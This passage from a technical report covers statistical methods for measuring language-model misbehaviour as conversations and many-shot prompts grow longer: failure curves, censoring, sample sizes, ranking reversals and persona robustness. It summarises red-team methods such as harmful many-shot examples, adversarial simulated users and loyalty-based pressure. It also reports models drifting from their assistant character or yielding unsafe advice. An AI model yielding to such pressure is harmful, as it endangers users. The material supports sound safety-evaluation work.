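Baumann and colleagues also found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and that 90% took less than a minute and a half, while one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. At 13 turns per session, about 1.3% of sessions would contain a turn that long if long turns occurred at random. Anthropic reports that in its own data, the duration reached by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median hardly changed. A test long enough to cover nearly all use in 2025 may therefore be too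 short a year later, even if typical use looks the same.

SWE-chat is not a representative sample. It covers developers who work in public repositories and chose to install the logging tool, and about 16% of its sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. It also misses sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, because the tool saves a log only when the developer commits code. If agents are more likely to fail in long sessions, some of the worst sessions may be missing.

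Much less public information is available about ordinary chat. In its 2025 posts, OpenAI describes short exchanges as "common" and extremely long sessions as a reason to suggest a break, but gives no distribution of lengths. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the length of an average chat would reveal little about these conversations. To choose a test length for crisis conversations, a developer would need the distribution of their lengths, which only the companies that run the chatbots have.

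## Reporting misbehaviour by turns or shots

Real sessions vary so much in length that no single test length suits every use. Testers can measure misbehaviour at several context lengths and publish the results as a curve. Readers need to know what each axis measures, because studies differ on both. To measure "time to first failure", for example, some studies count turns, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the attack strategies tried so far, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) counts repeated samples from the same prompt.

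### What a report should state

A dose-response report should cover at least these items:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Dose | The unit (turns, tokens or shots) and what the added context contains |
| Levels | Every dose tested, including the shortest and longest |
| Rate | The failure rate at each dose, with a confidence interval |
| Failure | What the judge counts as a failure, including any score threshold |
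| Sample | The number of independent conversations at each dose, and of distinct scenarios behind them |
| User | Whether the messages are fixed or adaptive, who or what writes them, and with what aim |
| Stopping rule | When conversations end, how many end early, and why |
| Harmless control | Results from harmless conversations of the same length, with the same judge |

Tokens, turns and shots aren't interchangeable. A context of 12,800 tokens could be one long document, a conversation of 20 turns of 640 tokens, or 128 shots of 100 tokens. The document contains no earlier behaviour by the model, the conversation contains the model's own earlier replies, and the shots may show an assistant misbehaving 128 times. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same document can be more tokens for one model than for another. Testers should plot misbehaviour against the unit they controlled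 and give typical values of the others beside it, for example "20 turns (median 9,000 tokens, no demonstrations)".

The user's strategy can matter as much as the number of turns or shots. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as AI companions, such as a simulated friend or partner. Another model played the user and tried to bring out a specific harmful behaviour over one, three, five or seven turns. They chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for this role, which had produced the highest failure rate of the models they compared. The reported failure rates therefore reflect an unusually effective simulated user, and a milder one would probably produce lower rates.

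A harmless control can show whether a long context has confused the model, as in the filler experiments. It also measures the judge's false alarms, which add up over a conversation. If a judge has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each safe response, it will flag at least one in 22% of 50-turn conversations where every response is safe. Missed failures lower the measured failure rate. In a sample of 400 conversations from Jamil and Schmitt, the automated judge flagged an unsafe response in 66.0%, while physicians flagged one in 70.5%.

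### Three curves from the same conversations

The vertical axis can show any of three quantities. The rate per response, *r*(*t*), is the share of all responses at turn *t* that are unsafe. The cumulative failure rate, *F*(*t*), is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe response by turn *t*. The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the share of conversations with no earlier unsafe response that have one at turn *t*. *F*(*t*) is one minus the product of 1 − *h* over turns 1 to *t*, so the cumulative and hazard curves can be calculated from each other. Neither can be calculated from *r*(*t*) alone, because *r*(*t*) doesn't show whether the same conversations keep failing.

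The medication study by Jamil and Schmitt provides all three curves because each of its 4,000 conversations ran for three turns regardless of the model's answers. The hazards at turns two and three exclude 31 conversations whose first response was classified as between safe and unsafe.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per response | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| Cumulative failure rate | 26.4% | about 66% | 71.6% |
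| Hazard | 26.4% | 53.7% | 16.6% |

More than half of all responses at turn three were unsafe, but only about one in six conversations with no failure in the first two turns failed at the third. Roughly nine in ten of the unsafe responses at turn three came from conversations that had already failed. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe response at turn two, 495 had a safe one at turn three. Such recoveries lower the rate per response but can't lower the cumulative rate.

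The hazard can fall without the models becoming more careful, because vulnerable conversations tend to fail early and leave the more resistant ones. Grok 4.3 and the two Claude models supplied 42% of the conversations that began safely, but 69% of those that still had no unsafe response after turn three. Part of the fall is therefore probably due to the changing mix of models. Testers can remove this effect by reporting hazards for each model separately, though easier scenarios will still be over-represented at late turns.

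The cumulative rate is useful for describing what a user is exposed to over a whole conversation, and the hazard for showing when a developer most needs to intervene. The transition point should come from the rate per response, since a cumulative curve eventually passes 50% under any constant hazard above zero.

The sum of the rates per response gives the expected number of unsafe responses in a conversation, which is how Li and colleagues' *TRACE* defines a dialogue's risk. In the medication study this sum is 1.42, although 28.4% of the conversations contained no unsafe response. For experiments with shots, the rate per response is enough, because each prompt produces only one response.

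Some studies count failures only in conversations that began with a good response. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, asked nine models 700 factual and academic questions and followed each with up to eight messages meant to sway the model. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct and recorded when the model first gave a wrong one. This measures how well a model sticks to a good answer, but it leaves out failures in the first response. In the medication study, of the conversations they each began safely, Llama 4 Maverick later failed in 79.5% and DeepSeek v4 Pro in 81.9%. Across all conversations, Llama failed more often than DeepSeek (90.6% compared with 86.6%), because more than half of its first responses were already unsafe.

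### Conversations that end early

Conversations can end early because real users leave or simulations break off. A conversation that ends at turn eight without misbehaviour doesn't show whether the model would have misbehaved by turn 30. Statisticians call such a case right-censored.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each conversation for as long as it lasts. For each turn, or block of turns, *j*, let *n*ⱼ be the number of conversations still running without a failure and *d*ⱼ the number that then fail. The estimated probability of surviving to turn *t* without a failure is the product, over all blocks up to *t*, of

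1 − *d*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ.

Suppose that a tester starts 200 conversations (the numbers are invented) and groups the turns in tens:

| Turns | Running at the start | Fail | Then end safely | Survive the block | Survive so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 200 | 4 | 26 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 11–20 | 170 | 17 | 53 | 0.90 | 0.882 |
| 21–30 | 100 | 20 | – | 0.80 | 0.706 |

The estimated failure rate by turn 30 is 29.4%. Dividing the 41 failures by all 200 conversations gives 20.5%, which is too low because it assumes the 79 conversations that ended early would all have stayed safe to turn 30. Leaving out those 79 gives 41 failures in 121 conversations, or 33.9%, which is too high because it discards the safe turns those conversations completed.

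Greenwood's formula gives the variance of the survival estimate *S* as approximately *S*² times the sum of *d*ⱼ / [*n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ)]. Here the standard error is 4.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 22% to 37%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the last block, which only 100 conversations reached, so testers should report how many conversations are still running at each dose.

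The estimator assumes that ending early is unrelated to risk. In the example, this means assuming that the 53 conversations that ended in the second block would have failed in the third at the same 20% rate as those that continued. If they would have failed at 40%, the estimate should be about 36%, and if none would have failed, about 23%. The data alone can't rule out either case. Without any assumption about the 79 conversations that ended early, the failure rate could be anywhere from 20.5% to 60%.

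The assumption fails if people who ask for something harmful give up after a few refusals. The conversations that continue then involve more persistent users, so the estimate is too high for users as a whole. The estimate is too low if a safety system cuts off the most dangerous conversations. An auditor that gives up on resistant models also biases the estimate, but one that stops as soon as it succeeds does not, because only the first failure counts.

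Liao and colleagues used Gemini to play the user. Its safety filter ended some conversations, which they excluded from the failure rates. Because such a filter is most likely to act when the content is extreme, the excluded conversations may have been riskier than the rest. The Kaplan–Meier method can't correct for that, but testers can report how many conversations a filter removed at each length, and what the failure rate would be if all of those counted as failures.

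### Whole-dialogue measures in practice

Some researchers already publish several measures side by side. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to stay safe over several turns and tested them on 3,227 dialogues of one to ten turns, averaging 6.34. The table shows results for the smaller of their two main models, averaged over five test sets.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
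|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with any unsafe response | 82.1% | 32.2% |
| Dialogues with an unsafe final response | 55.7% | 2.6% |
| Average of each dialogue's lowest safety score (−3 to 3) | −1.23 | 1.31 |
| Kaplan–Meier survival to turn 8 | 6.0% | 67.7% |

After training, scoring only the last response would give a failure rate of 2.6%, although almost a third of the dialogues contained an unsafe response. Before training, 82.1% of dialogues contained a failure, whereas the survival figure implies that 94% would fail by turn eight. Many dialogues ended before turn eight, which could explain the gap, but the two measures may also use different cut-offs for an unsafe response.

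The cut-off for failure has a large effect on survival. Hu and colleagues normally count a score below 2 as a failure, which includes bare refusals because their scoring guide gives these a 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 3, correct refusals that lecture the user also count as failures. As the cut-off rose from 0 to 3, survival to turn ten fell from 80% to 42% after training, and from 9% to 2% before it. Training helped at every cut-off, but only the cut-off of 0 restricts failures to responses that the guide describes as harmful.

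Another common format gives one failure rate for each dialogue length. *SafeMT* (2025) uses single prompts and dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns, and reports that harmful responses generally increased with length. When Hu and colleagues ran their untrained model on this benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 25.6% at two turns to 41.9% at four, then fell to 33.5% at eight. A cumulative failure rate for one fixed set of conversations can't fall, so these rates must come from different dialogues or from only part of each one. Readers therefore shouldn't treat them as one minus a survival curve.

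### Beyond the longest tested context

In the companion study, the average failure rate was 9.8% over one turn, 19.7% over three, 25.1% over five and 28.1% over seven. Each increase was a little over half the previous one. If that pattern continued, the rate would level off at about 32%. If the hazard instead stayed at about 2% per turn, its level between five and seven turns, the rate would reach 71% by turn 50.

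A tester can check such forecasts by setting aside the longest result and predicting it from the shorter ones. The first three rates imply 28.0% at seven turns under the levelling-off pattern and 30.1% under a constant hazard. The measured rate of 28.1% supports levelling off, but a correct forecast two turns ahead is weak evidence about turn 50.

A more complex statistical model doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues fitted several families of survival curves to their conversations about factual questions. Two of these, the Weibull and the log-logistic, both scored 0.874 at ranking conversations by how soon they failed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Weibull hazard can keep rising indefinitely, but a log-logistic hazard must eventually fall. Both curves can fit eight turns of data about equally well, so the data can leave the long-run risk undecided.

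Hazards can also rise again after a quiet period. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can take one treat now or wait for two. Language-model agents had 20 steps at which to claim a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs of eight mostly older models, the hazard was nearly flat in some models and spiked early in others. In a third group, it spiked early, fell, and rose again in steps 14 to 19. A ten-step test of that group would have missed the second rise.

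The agents' stated reasons also changed. Among runs that failed in the first six steps, 42.6% of the explanations cited impulse or craving. Among those that failed in the last six, the share was 16.0%, and explanations about costs and benefits or fatigue were more common. These explanations may not reflect what caused the choice, but they suggest that late failures can differ in kind from early ones. Taking a reward early is a much milder failure than giving dangerous advice, so failures in safety tests may not follow the same timing.

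*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) divides the probability of a first failure among the turns up to a fixed horizon, plus one category for "later than the horizon". This convention would also suit test reports. A conversation that stays safe to the end of a test would go into the last category, which doesn't imply that it would have stayed safe indefinitely. For shots, the formula for the transition point can also give a number far beyond the longest prompt tested. Testers should label that number a forecast and give the range that other well-fitting curves would predict.

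### Sample sizes for rare failures

If a test of *n* independent conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about 300 conversations when the rate is 1%, 3,000 when it is 0.1%, and 3 million when it is one in a million. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* gives one in a million as an example failure rate for a well-trained model, and notes that the typical ten or so samples per prompt will miss such failures.

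Measuring a change in the misbehaviour rate takes more conversations than detecting a failure. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate, a tester needs about 2,300 conversations at each number of turns or shots being compared. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. Only conversations that reach the length being tested count towards these totals, so if half of all conversations end before turn 50, a tester measuring the rate at turn 50 must start twice as many.

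Conversations also have to be independent to count in full. Salmani and Lewis produced their 2,500 long conversations for each model and request by running 50 branches from each of 50 random seeds. If conversations from the same seed are correlated, the effective sample size is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of conversations per seed and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), 2,500 conversations would carry as much information as about 420 independent ones.

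Jamil and Schmitt calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly and randomly sampling the 500 scenarios with replacement, keeping all eight models' conversations about each scenario together. Treating the 12,000 responses as independent would generally have made the intervals too narrow.

### Testing a few widely spaced doses

Long conversations take a lot of compute because the model has to read the whole history before every response. At 500 tokens per turn, the model reads about 7,500 tokens in total over a 5-turn conversation and about 640,000 over a 50-turn conversation, or 85 times as many. Storing the computation for text the model has already read avoids much of this rereading. A test can also avoid it by placing a fixed 50-turn history in the prompt and asking for one response, since the model then reads the 25,000 tokens only once.

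With a limited budget, it is usually better to test fewer doses (numbers of turns or shots) and run more conversations at each. A tester with 2,000 conversations, split evenly, could measure a 10% failure rate to within about 2.6 percentage points at each of four doses, or about 5.9 points at each of 20. Spacing the doses by a constant factor, as in 1, 4, 16 and 64 turns, covers a wide range with few doses.

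Testing at even two lengths can reveal a difference between models that a short test misses. In the companion study, MiMo V2.6 Pro and MiniMax-M3 failed at almost the same rate over one turn (2.7% and 2.6%), but at 9.9% and 18.5% over seven turns.

The companion study suggests that counting the failures at each earlier turn of the longest conversations wouldn't reproduce the results of the short tests, although running only the longest conversations would save more. Of the seven-turn conversations that failed, 16.4% first failed at turn one, or about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations. The failure rate in the separate one-turn tests was 9.8%. The simulated user may have pressed harder when it had only one message, or the judge may have cited a later, clearer example of the same failure. Running only the longest conversations is suitable for estimating hazards within them, but not for predicting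 the result of a complete short conversation.

The main risk of spacing doses widely is that a sharp transition falls between two of them. In the invented example used earlier for the mathematical model, the misbehaviour rate is 1.8% at 4 shots and 88% at 64. A tester who tried only those two doses would know only that the transition lies somewhere between them. Testing 16 shots (12%) and 32 shots (42%) as well would narrow it to between 32 and 64. Choosing each new dose between the two that bracket the transition takes far fewer tests than trying every number of shots.

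That search works only if the first few doses show a change. If misbehaviour rises and then falls, as it did in Gemini 3.1 Pro after examples of bad financial advice, both ends of the range can look safe. At least one or two intermediate doses are therefore worth including even when the shortest and longest tests agree.

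## Whether a single robustness score is meaningful

A dose-response curve takes several numbers to report, but people choosing between models usually want one. A robustness score is a single number meant to say how well a model keeps its intended behaviour when prompts vary. One argument against relying on such a score goes like this:

1. Invariance, meaning that a trait stays the same, is always invariance across some set of prompts.
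2. Traits that hold under weak prompts can move under strong ones.
3. Models can rank differently under weak prompts than under strong ones.
4. So a score that doesn't state the strength of the prompts behind it does not order models.

The strength of a prompt is how hard it pushes the model towards a behaviour, through its content as well as its length.

### Invariance across which prompts?

Invariance is, almost by definition, relative to a set of prompts. Let *r*(*x*) be the rate of a behaviour after prompt *x*. The behaviour is invariant across a set of prompts, within some tolerance, if the highest and lowest values of *r*(*x*) in the set differ by no more than that tolerance. Adding prompts to the set can widen this gap but never narrow it, so a tester can make any model look more invariant by testing fewer or milder prompts. A developer might want a model to refuse to help with nerve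 agents after every possible prompt, but no finite test could establish that it does.

Scores with similar names can cover very different sets of conditions. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had 15 models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing assigned characters. Its "moral robustness" score measures how little a model's ratings vary when it receives the same character and question again. A separate score, "moral susceptibility", measures how much the average ratings vary between characters. Robustness differed between models by more than a factor of ten, whereas the most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. High moral robustness shows only that a model's answers are repeatable, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the model keeps its moral views whichever character it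 plays.

*PTCBENCH* (2026) illustrates the same point with personality questionnaires. Scores hardly varied between repeated measurements under neutral conditions, but they changed when the prompt described an event or a location, such as a bar or a workplace.

### From weak prompts to strong ones

The persona experiments show that a model can display a trait on a questionnaire given without examples and lose it after a hundred examples. However, Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so their results do not show that most traits would change. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, remained safe through all three turns of the Japanese medical-ethics conversations.

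The claim also needs a definition of strength that doesn't depend on the result. If "strong" means "able to move the trait", the claim is true by definition and gives no information about models. Length can't be the definition either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved more after a few examples of bad financial advice than after many.

Many persona tests use very short prompts. One in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) is "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that trained traits often persisted under prompts roughly like this one. They trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to prefer either "thinking" (logic and consistency) or "feeling" (empathy and personal values), a distinction from the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire. They then gave the models a two-sentence instruction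 to make decisions in the opposite way. The tasks included interpreting indirect answers, choosing between lotteries and responding to travel proposals. The trained preference kept its direction in 73.9% of 138 comparisons and reversed in the rest.

Checking only whether a difference keeps its direction is a lenient test. In one task, the model chose between two machines after seeing fewer results from one of them. The original Llama 3.2 3B picked the less-observed machine 74.3% of the time, and the version trained to prefer feeling picked it 31.3% of the time. When the prompt told the feeling version to favour thinking, the figure rose to 66.3%. The prompt removed about four fifths of the trained difference, but the comparison still counts as retained because 66.3% is below 74.3%. If the prompts had erased every trained preference and left only random variation, about half of the comparisons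 would have kept their direction.

The study therefore shows that trained traits partly survive a short opposing instruction. All the opposing prompts were short, so the study didn't test whether the traits would survive a hundred opposing examples.

### Two models that swap places

The log-odds formula from Bigelow and colleagues shows how a ranking can change with prompt strength:

log-odds = *b* + γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ

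Model A is the invented model used earlier, with *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Model B has the same α but *b* = −8 and γ = 2, so it starts out safer and responds more strongly to examples.

| Shots | Model A misbehaves | Model B misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 4.7% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 98% |

B misbehaves about one seventh as often as A with no examples, but about four times as often with 16. The curves cross at four examples, where −6 + √*N* = −8 + 2√*N*. When two models have the same α, their curves can cross only if the model that starts out safer also responds more strongly to examples. If α also differs, the curves can cross twice.

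Some real models may resemble B. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from harmful examples. A larger model that refuses short requests more reliably than a smaller one could therefore still misbehave more often once the prompt contains enough of those examples.

### Rankings on the Chinese adolescent benchmark

LongSafety found two real models that were equally safe on bare instructions but 27 points apart with documents. Bloom's self-preference rankings agreed only moderately across conversation lengths. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* shows a clear reversal. It tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single prompts and 100 four-turn conversations, using the same user messages for every model. A judge scored each response or conversation from −2 (clearly helps the user towards harm) to +2 (safe and helpful). The table shows average scores for six models.

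| Model | Single prompts (rank) | Conversations (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.14 (1st) | 0.65 (joint 3rd) |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.87 (2nd) | 0.08 (6th) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.71 (3rd) | −0.22 (8th) |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.46 (6th) | 1.31 (1st) |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.14 (8th) | 0.61 (5th) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.54 (13th) | −1.53 (13th) |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal between InternLM2.5-20B and GLM-4-32B, because their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on either set.

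The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.732, in large part because the same four models occupy the bottom four places in both. Among the other nine, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.20, and 15 of the 36 pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings. Dropping the weakest models tends to lower a correlation, and nine models are too few for a precise estimate. Still, someone choosing a model would probably choose from those nine, and the single-prompt ranking would be a poor guide to how they compare in the conversations.

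The two sets contain different material, and which one is harder depends on the model. The conversations were harder on average, but four of the 13 models scored higher on them than on the single prompts.

The judge might also have affected the ranking. It disagreed with a human annotator on 40 of 150 items and gave the lower score on 38 of them. The annotator's sample included no GLM models, so it can't show whether the judge was equally strict with GLM-4-32B, which gained the most places.

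Rankings also varied with the kind of pressure, even among conversations of the same length. In ten conversations, the user built a relationship with the model and then used it to apply pressure, for example by invoking loyalty. GLM-4-32B, which ranked first on conversations overall, received negative scores in six of these ten, compared with four for InternLM2.5-20B.

### How image researchers state the size of an alteration

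People who test image classifiers faced a similar problem earlier. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, but an error rate means very little without the size of the changes. Researchers therefore report the error rate for changes up to a stated size, often 8/255, which means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the error rate against size, so that the result no longer depends on one chosen size.

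Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed why this matters. They measured the error rates of classifiers trained by different methods to resist alterations:

| Training method | Up to 1/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
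| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Maximum margin for several measures of size | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training was the best of the four methods at the smallest size and the worst at the largest. Yet 12 of the 22 recent conference papers that Risse and colleagues examined reported results for only one size.

They also proved that testing a few more sizes can't guarantee a complete ranking. For any two sets of sizes with none in common, there can be two classifiers where one is more robust at every size in the first set and the other is more robust at every size in the second. The proof uses specially constructed data, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

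Robustness curves cross often in some settings and rarely in others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared 30 robust classifiers in *Adversarial Frontiers*. On one dataset, when they measured the overall change to an image, 17 of 20 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking as the permitted size varied. When they instead measured the largest change to any colour value, only one pair of classifiers had curves that crossed beyond the standard size.

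The comparison with images fails in one important respect because prompts have no agreed measure of size. Anyone can calculate the size of an image alteration from the pixels alone. Image researchers use several measures, and a classifier that resists alterations under one may be weak under another, but each measure is well defined. Counting tokens, turns or shots measures a prompt's length but ignores its content.

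*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) suggests a possible unit. It compares two prompts that differ in one attribute of a persona, such as tolerance for risk, and measures how far the log-odds of the model's answer shift. This unit would fit the formula above, but the shift depends on the model as well as the prompt. If testers chose prompts that moved every model by two units, they would remove the difference in responsiveness they wanted to measure.

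Testers could instead measure each prompt's average effect on a fixed panel of reference models and use that as the prompt's strength when testing new models. This would work only if the same prompts were strong for most models. Random padding raised refusals in GPT-4.1-nano and lowered them in Grok 4 Fast, so some prompts may even have opposite effects on different models.

Image tests also assume that a small alteration, such as adding slight noise to a picture of a cat, leaves the correct label unchanged. But a prompt can change which response is correct. A model that speaks rudely after a request to play a rude character has done what the user asked, so a change in behaviour isn't automatically an error.

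Misbehaviour can fall as a prompt gets longer, as it did in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas the error rate for images can't fall as the permitted alteration gets larger, because a larger limit still permits every smaller alteration. Testers could copy the image convention by reporting the highest misbehaviour rate found at any dose up to a limit.

### What each summary number hides

A single score is enough to rank two models if their curves never cross. Testing at any dose then gives the same ranking, except for ties where both models almost always or almost never misbehave. But showing that the curves don't cross requires tests at more than one dose. If the log-odds formula held with the same α for both models, and they ranked the same way at the shortest and longest doses tested, they would also rank that way at every dose in between, though not necessarily outside that range.

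When curves do cross, a tester can still combine the results into a single number. The table applies several summaries to the invented models.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with no examples | 0.25% | 0.03% | B |
| Average over 0, 1 and 4 shots | 0.9% | 0.7% | B |
| Average over 0, 1, 4 and 16 shots | 3.7% | 13.0% | A |
| Shots needed to reach a 1% rate | 2.0 | 2.9 | B |
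| Shots needed to reach a 50% rate | 36 | 16 | A |
| Highest rate up to 16 shots | 12% | 50% | A |
| Highest rate up to 256 shots | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Neither |

An average weighted by real use is much more meaningful, because it estimates how often a model will misbehave in a particular product. Calculating it requires knowing how often people use prompts of each strength, and rare prompts can change which model has the lower average. If every prompt contained either no examples or 16, B would have the lower average only if fewer than about one prompt in 180 contained 16. A small error in estimating that share could reverse the ranking.

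An average also hides where the failures occur. On the adolescent benchmark, InternLM2.5-20B had the best average on single prompts, and only 14.8% of its scores were negative. But it received negative scores on 12 of the 15 prompts about teenagers meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. The other models also failed on most of these prompts, so choosing the model with the best average wouldn't have avoided these failures.

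The transition point doesn't measure the rate at lower doses. Ranking by it would put A above B, even though B behaves much better on short prompts. A 50% threshold is also far too high for serious harms. Lowering it to 1% reverses the order of A and B, so testers should choose a threshold that reflects how serious the harm is.

A worst-case figure suits a developer who expects determined attackers. It needs a stated limit on the prompts, because models A and B both misbehave almost every time when given enough examples. The figure also depends on how well the tester searched. Scionis and colleagues point out that a classifier may appear robust only because the attack was weak, and a language model may likewise appear robust only because the auditor was unskilled.

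Scionis and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require choosing a size. They divide the area under a classifier's accuracy curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most resistant classifier in the comparison for each image. The score ranges from 0 to 1 but, like Petri's scores, is mainly useful for comparisons. Adding a better classifier to the comparison can lower every other classifier's score.

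For prompts, such an area would also depend on whether the tester uses a linear or logarithmic horizontal axis. A linear axis gives shots 10 to 100 ten times as much width as shots 1 to 10, while a logarithmic axis gives both ranges the same width. When two curves cross, the choice of axis can change which model scores higher.

### The network and the character

Invariance tests that use personas are also hard to interpret, because the same network can produce many characters. If a model gives the same answers when it plays a lawyer and when it plays a pirate, the consistency could be a property of the network or only of those two characters.

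A model may give stable answers under a persona prompt because it never took on the persona. In their work on the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues found that models asked to play roles close to their usual one, such as a lawyer, typically gave advice in that role while still describing themselves as AI. Stable answers under such a prompt are weak evidence of robustness, because the character has barely changed. Testers can use a separate measure to check whether the persona took effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a questionnaire, on which three original models gave between 87% and 96% "feeling" answers after a short prompt for feeling, and between 2% and 9% after a prompt for thinking. The prompts clearly had an effect, although trained preferences often survived them in other tasks.

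The two characters may also share the trait. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters built on the same model. When users asked for advice, a sceptical character added precautions, such as documenting a coworker's behaviour before involving a manager. The paper suggests that the core of the advice came from the shared model and the less central parts came from the persona. The comparison used only two prompts, and the characters had no obvious reason to disagree about the core. To learn whether a trait persists across characters, testers should include some that they expect to lack it.

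Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with an "evil" persona in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between pairs of tasks, then trained a probe to predict these preferences from the network's activations. Without a persona prompt, the probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones in Gemma. When the prompt made Gemma play the evil persona, the same probe rated harmful tasks higher. A similar probe that used only a separate model's encoding of the text did not reverse its ratings, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change.

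Gilg and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six personas in Gemma, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% to about 95%, depending on which task's activations they added the direction to. The network therefore seems to reuse some of the same mechanism to represent different characters' preferences, even though those preferences differ. The reuse is only partial, because probes worked best on the persona they were trained on.

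The researchers found no clear sign of an underlying preference that persisted across all the personas, but they tested only two models and seven personas, so one could still exist. Stable answers across a few personas are therefore weak evidence of a fixed preference in the network. Answers that change with the persona also don't show that the network is internally disorganised.

Lu and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion using a different method. In Gemma 2 27B, the main dimensions along which characters differ were nearly identical before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They conclude that this training moves a model towards the assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there. If so, a persona test mainly measures how strongly a given set of prompts can pull the model away from that character.

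### Weak disposition or successful instruction

A model that gives psychopathic answers after 128 examples may be only weakly disposed to answer otherwise, or it may have correctly inferred that the prompt calls for such answers. The developer's intent determines which explanation matters for safety.

A model's tone, format and fictional role should change on request. A model that stayed polite while playing a villain would score well on invariance but play the role badly. However, a model should keep refusing to help with weapons even when someone asks it to stop refusing, so changing its behaviour in that case is a failure. A robustness score that averages over both kinds of trait would penalise some models for following legitimate instructions.

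However, instructions can't easily explain every change. The models in the therapy-like conversations drifted away from their assistant persona even though nobody asked them to. By contrast, documents containing reckless financial advice had a large effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro only when the prompt also asked it to continue in the same style.

Testers could separate the two explanations by telling the model, after the long prompt, that the exercise is over and then asking a new question that reveals the same trait. If the behaviour stops at once, the model was probably playing a part, but if it continues, the context has had an effect that remains after the instruction is cancelled. One character in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* offered to step out of its role if the user's problem was real, which suggests that some models can already distinguish a performance from a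 serious request.

Another test would compare γ for a harmful trait with γ for a harmless task, such as learning swapped labels from examples. A model with a high γ on both learns quickly in general, while a high γ on the harmful trait alone would indicate a specific weakness. A user would face the same risk in either case, because the model would misbehave at the same rate after the same harmful examples.

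The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. If the model is following a pattern in the prompt, a system message that labels the examples as untrusted may be enough, as it was in the small test on Gemini. That message may not help when a model drifts without any instruction. For that case, Lu and colleagues tried limiting the network's activations to their normal range along the Assistant Axis and report fewer harmful or bizarre responses with no loss of capability.
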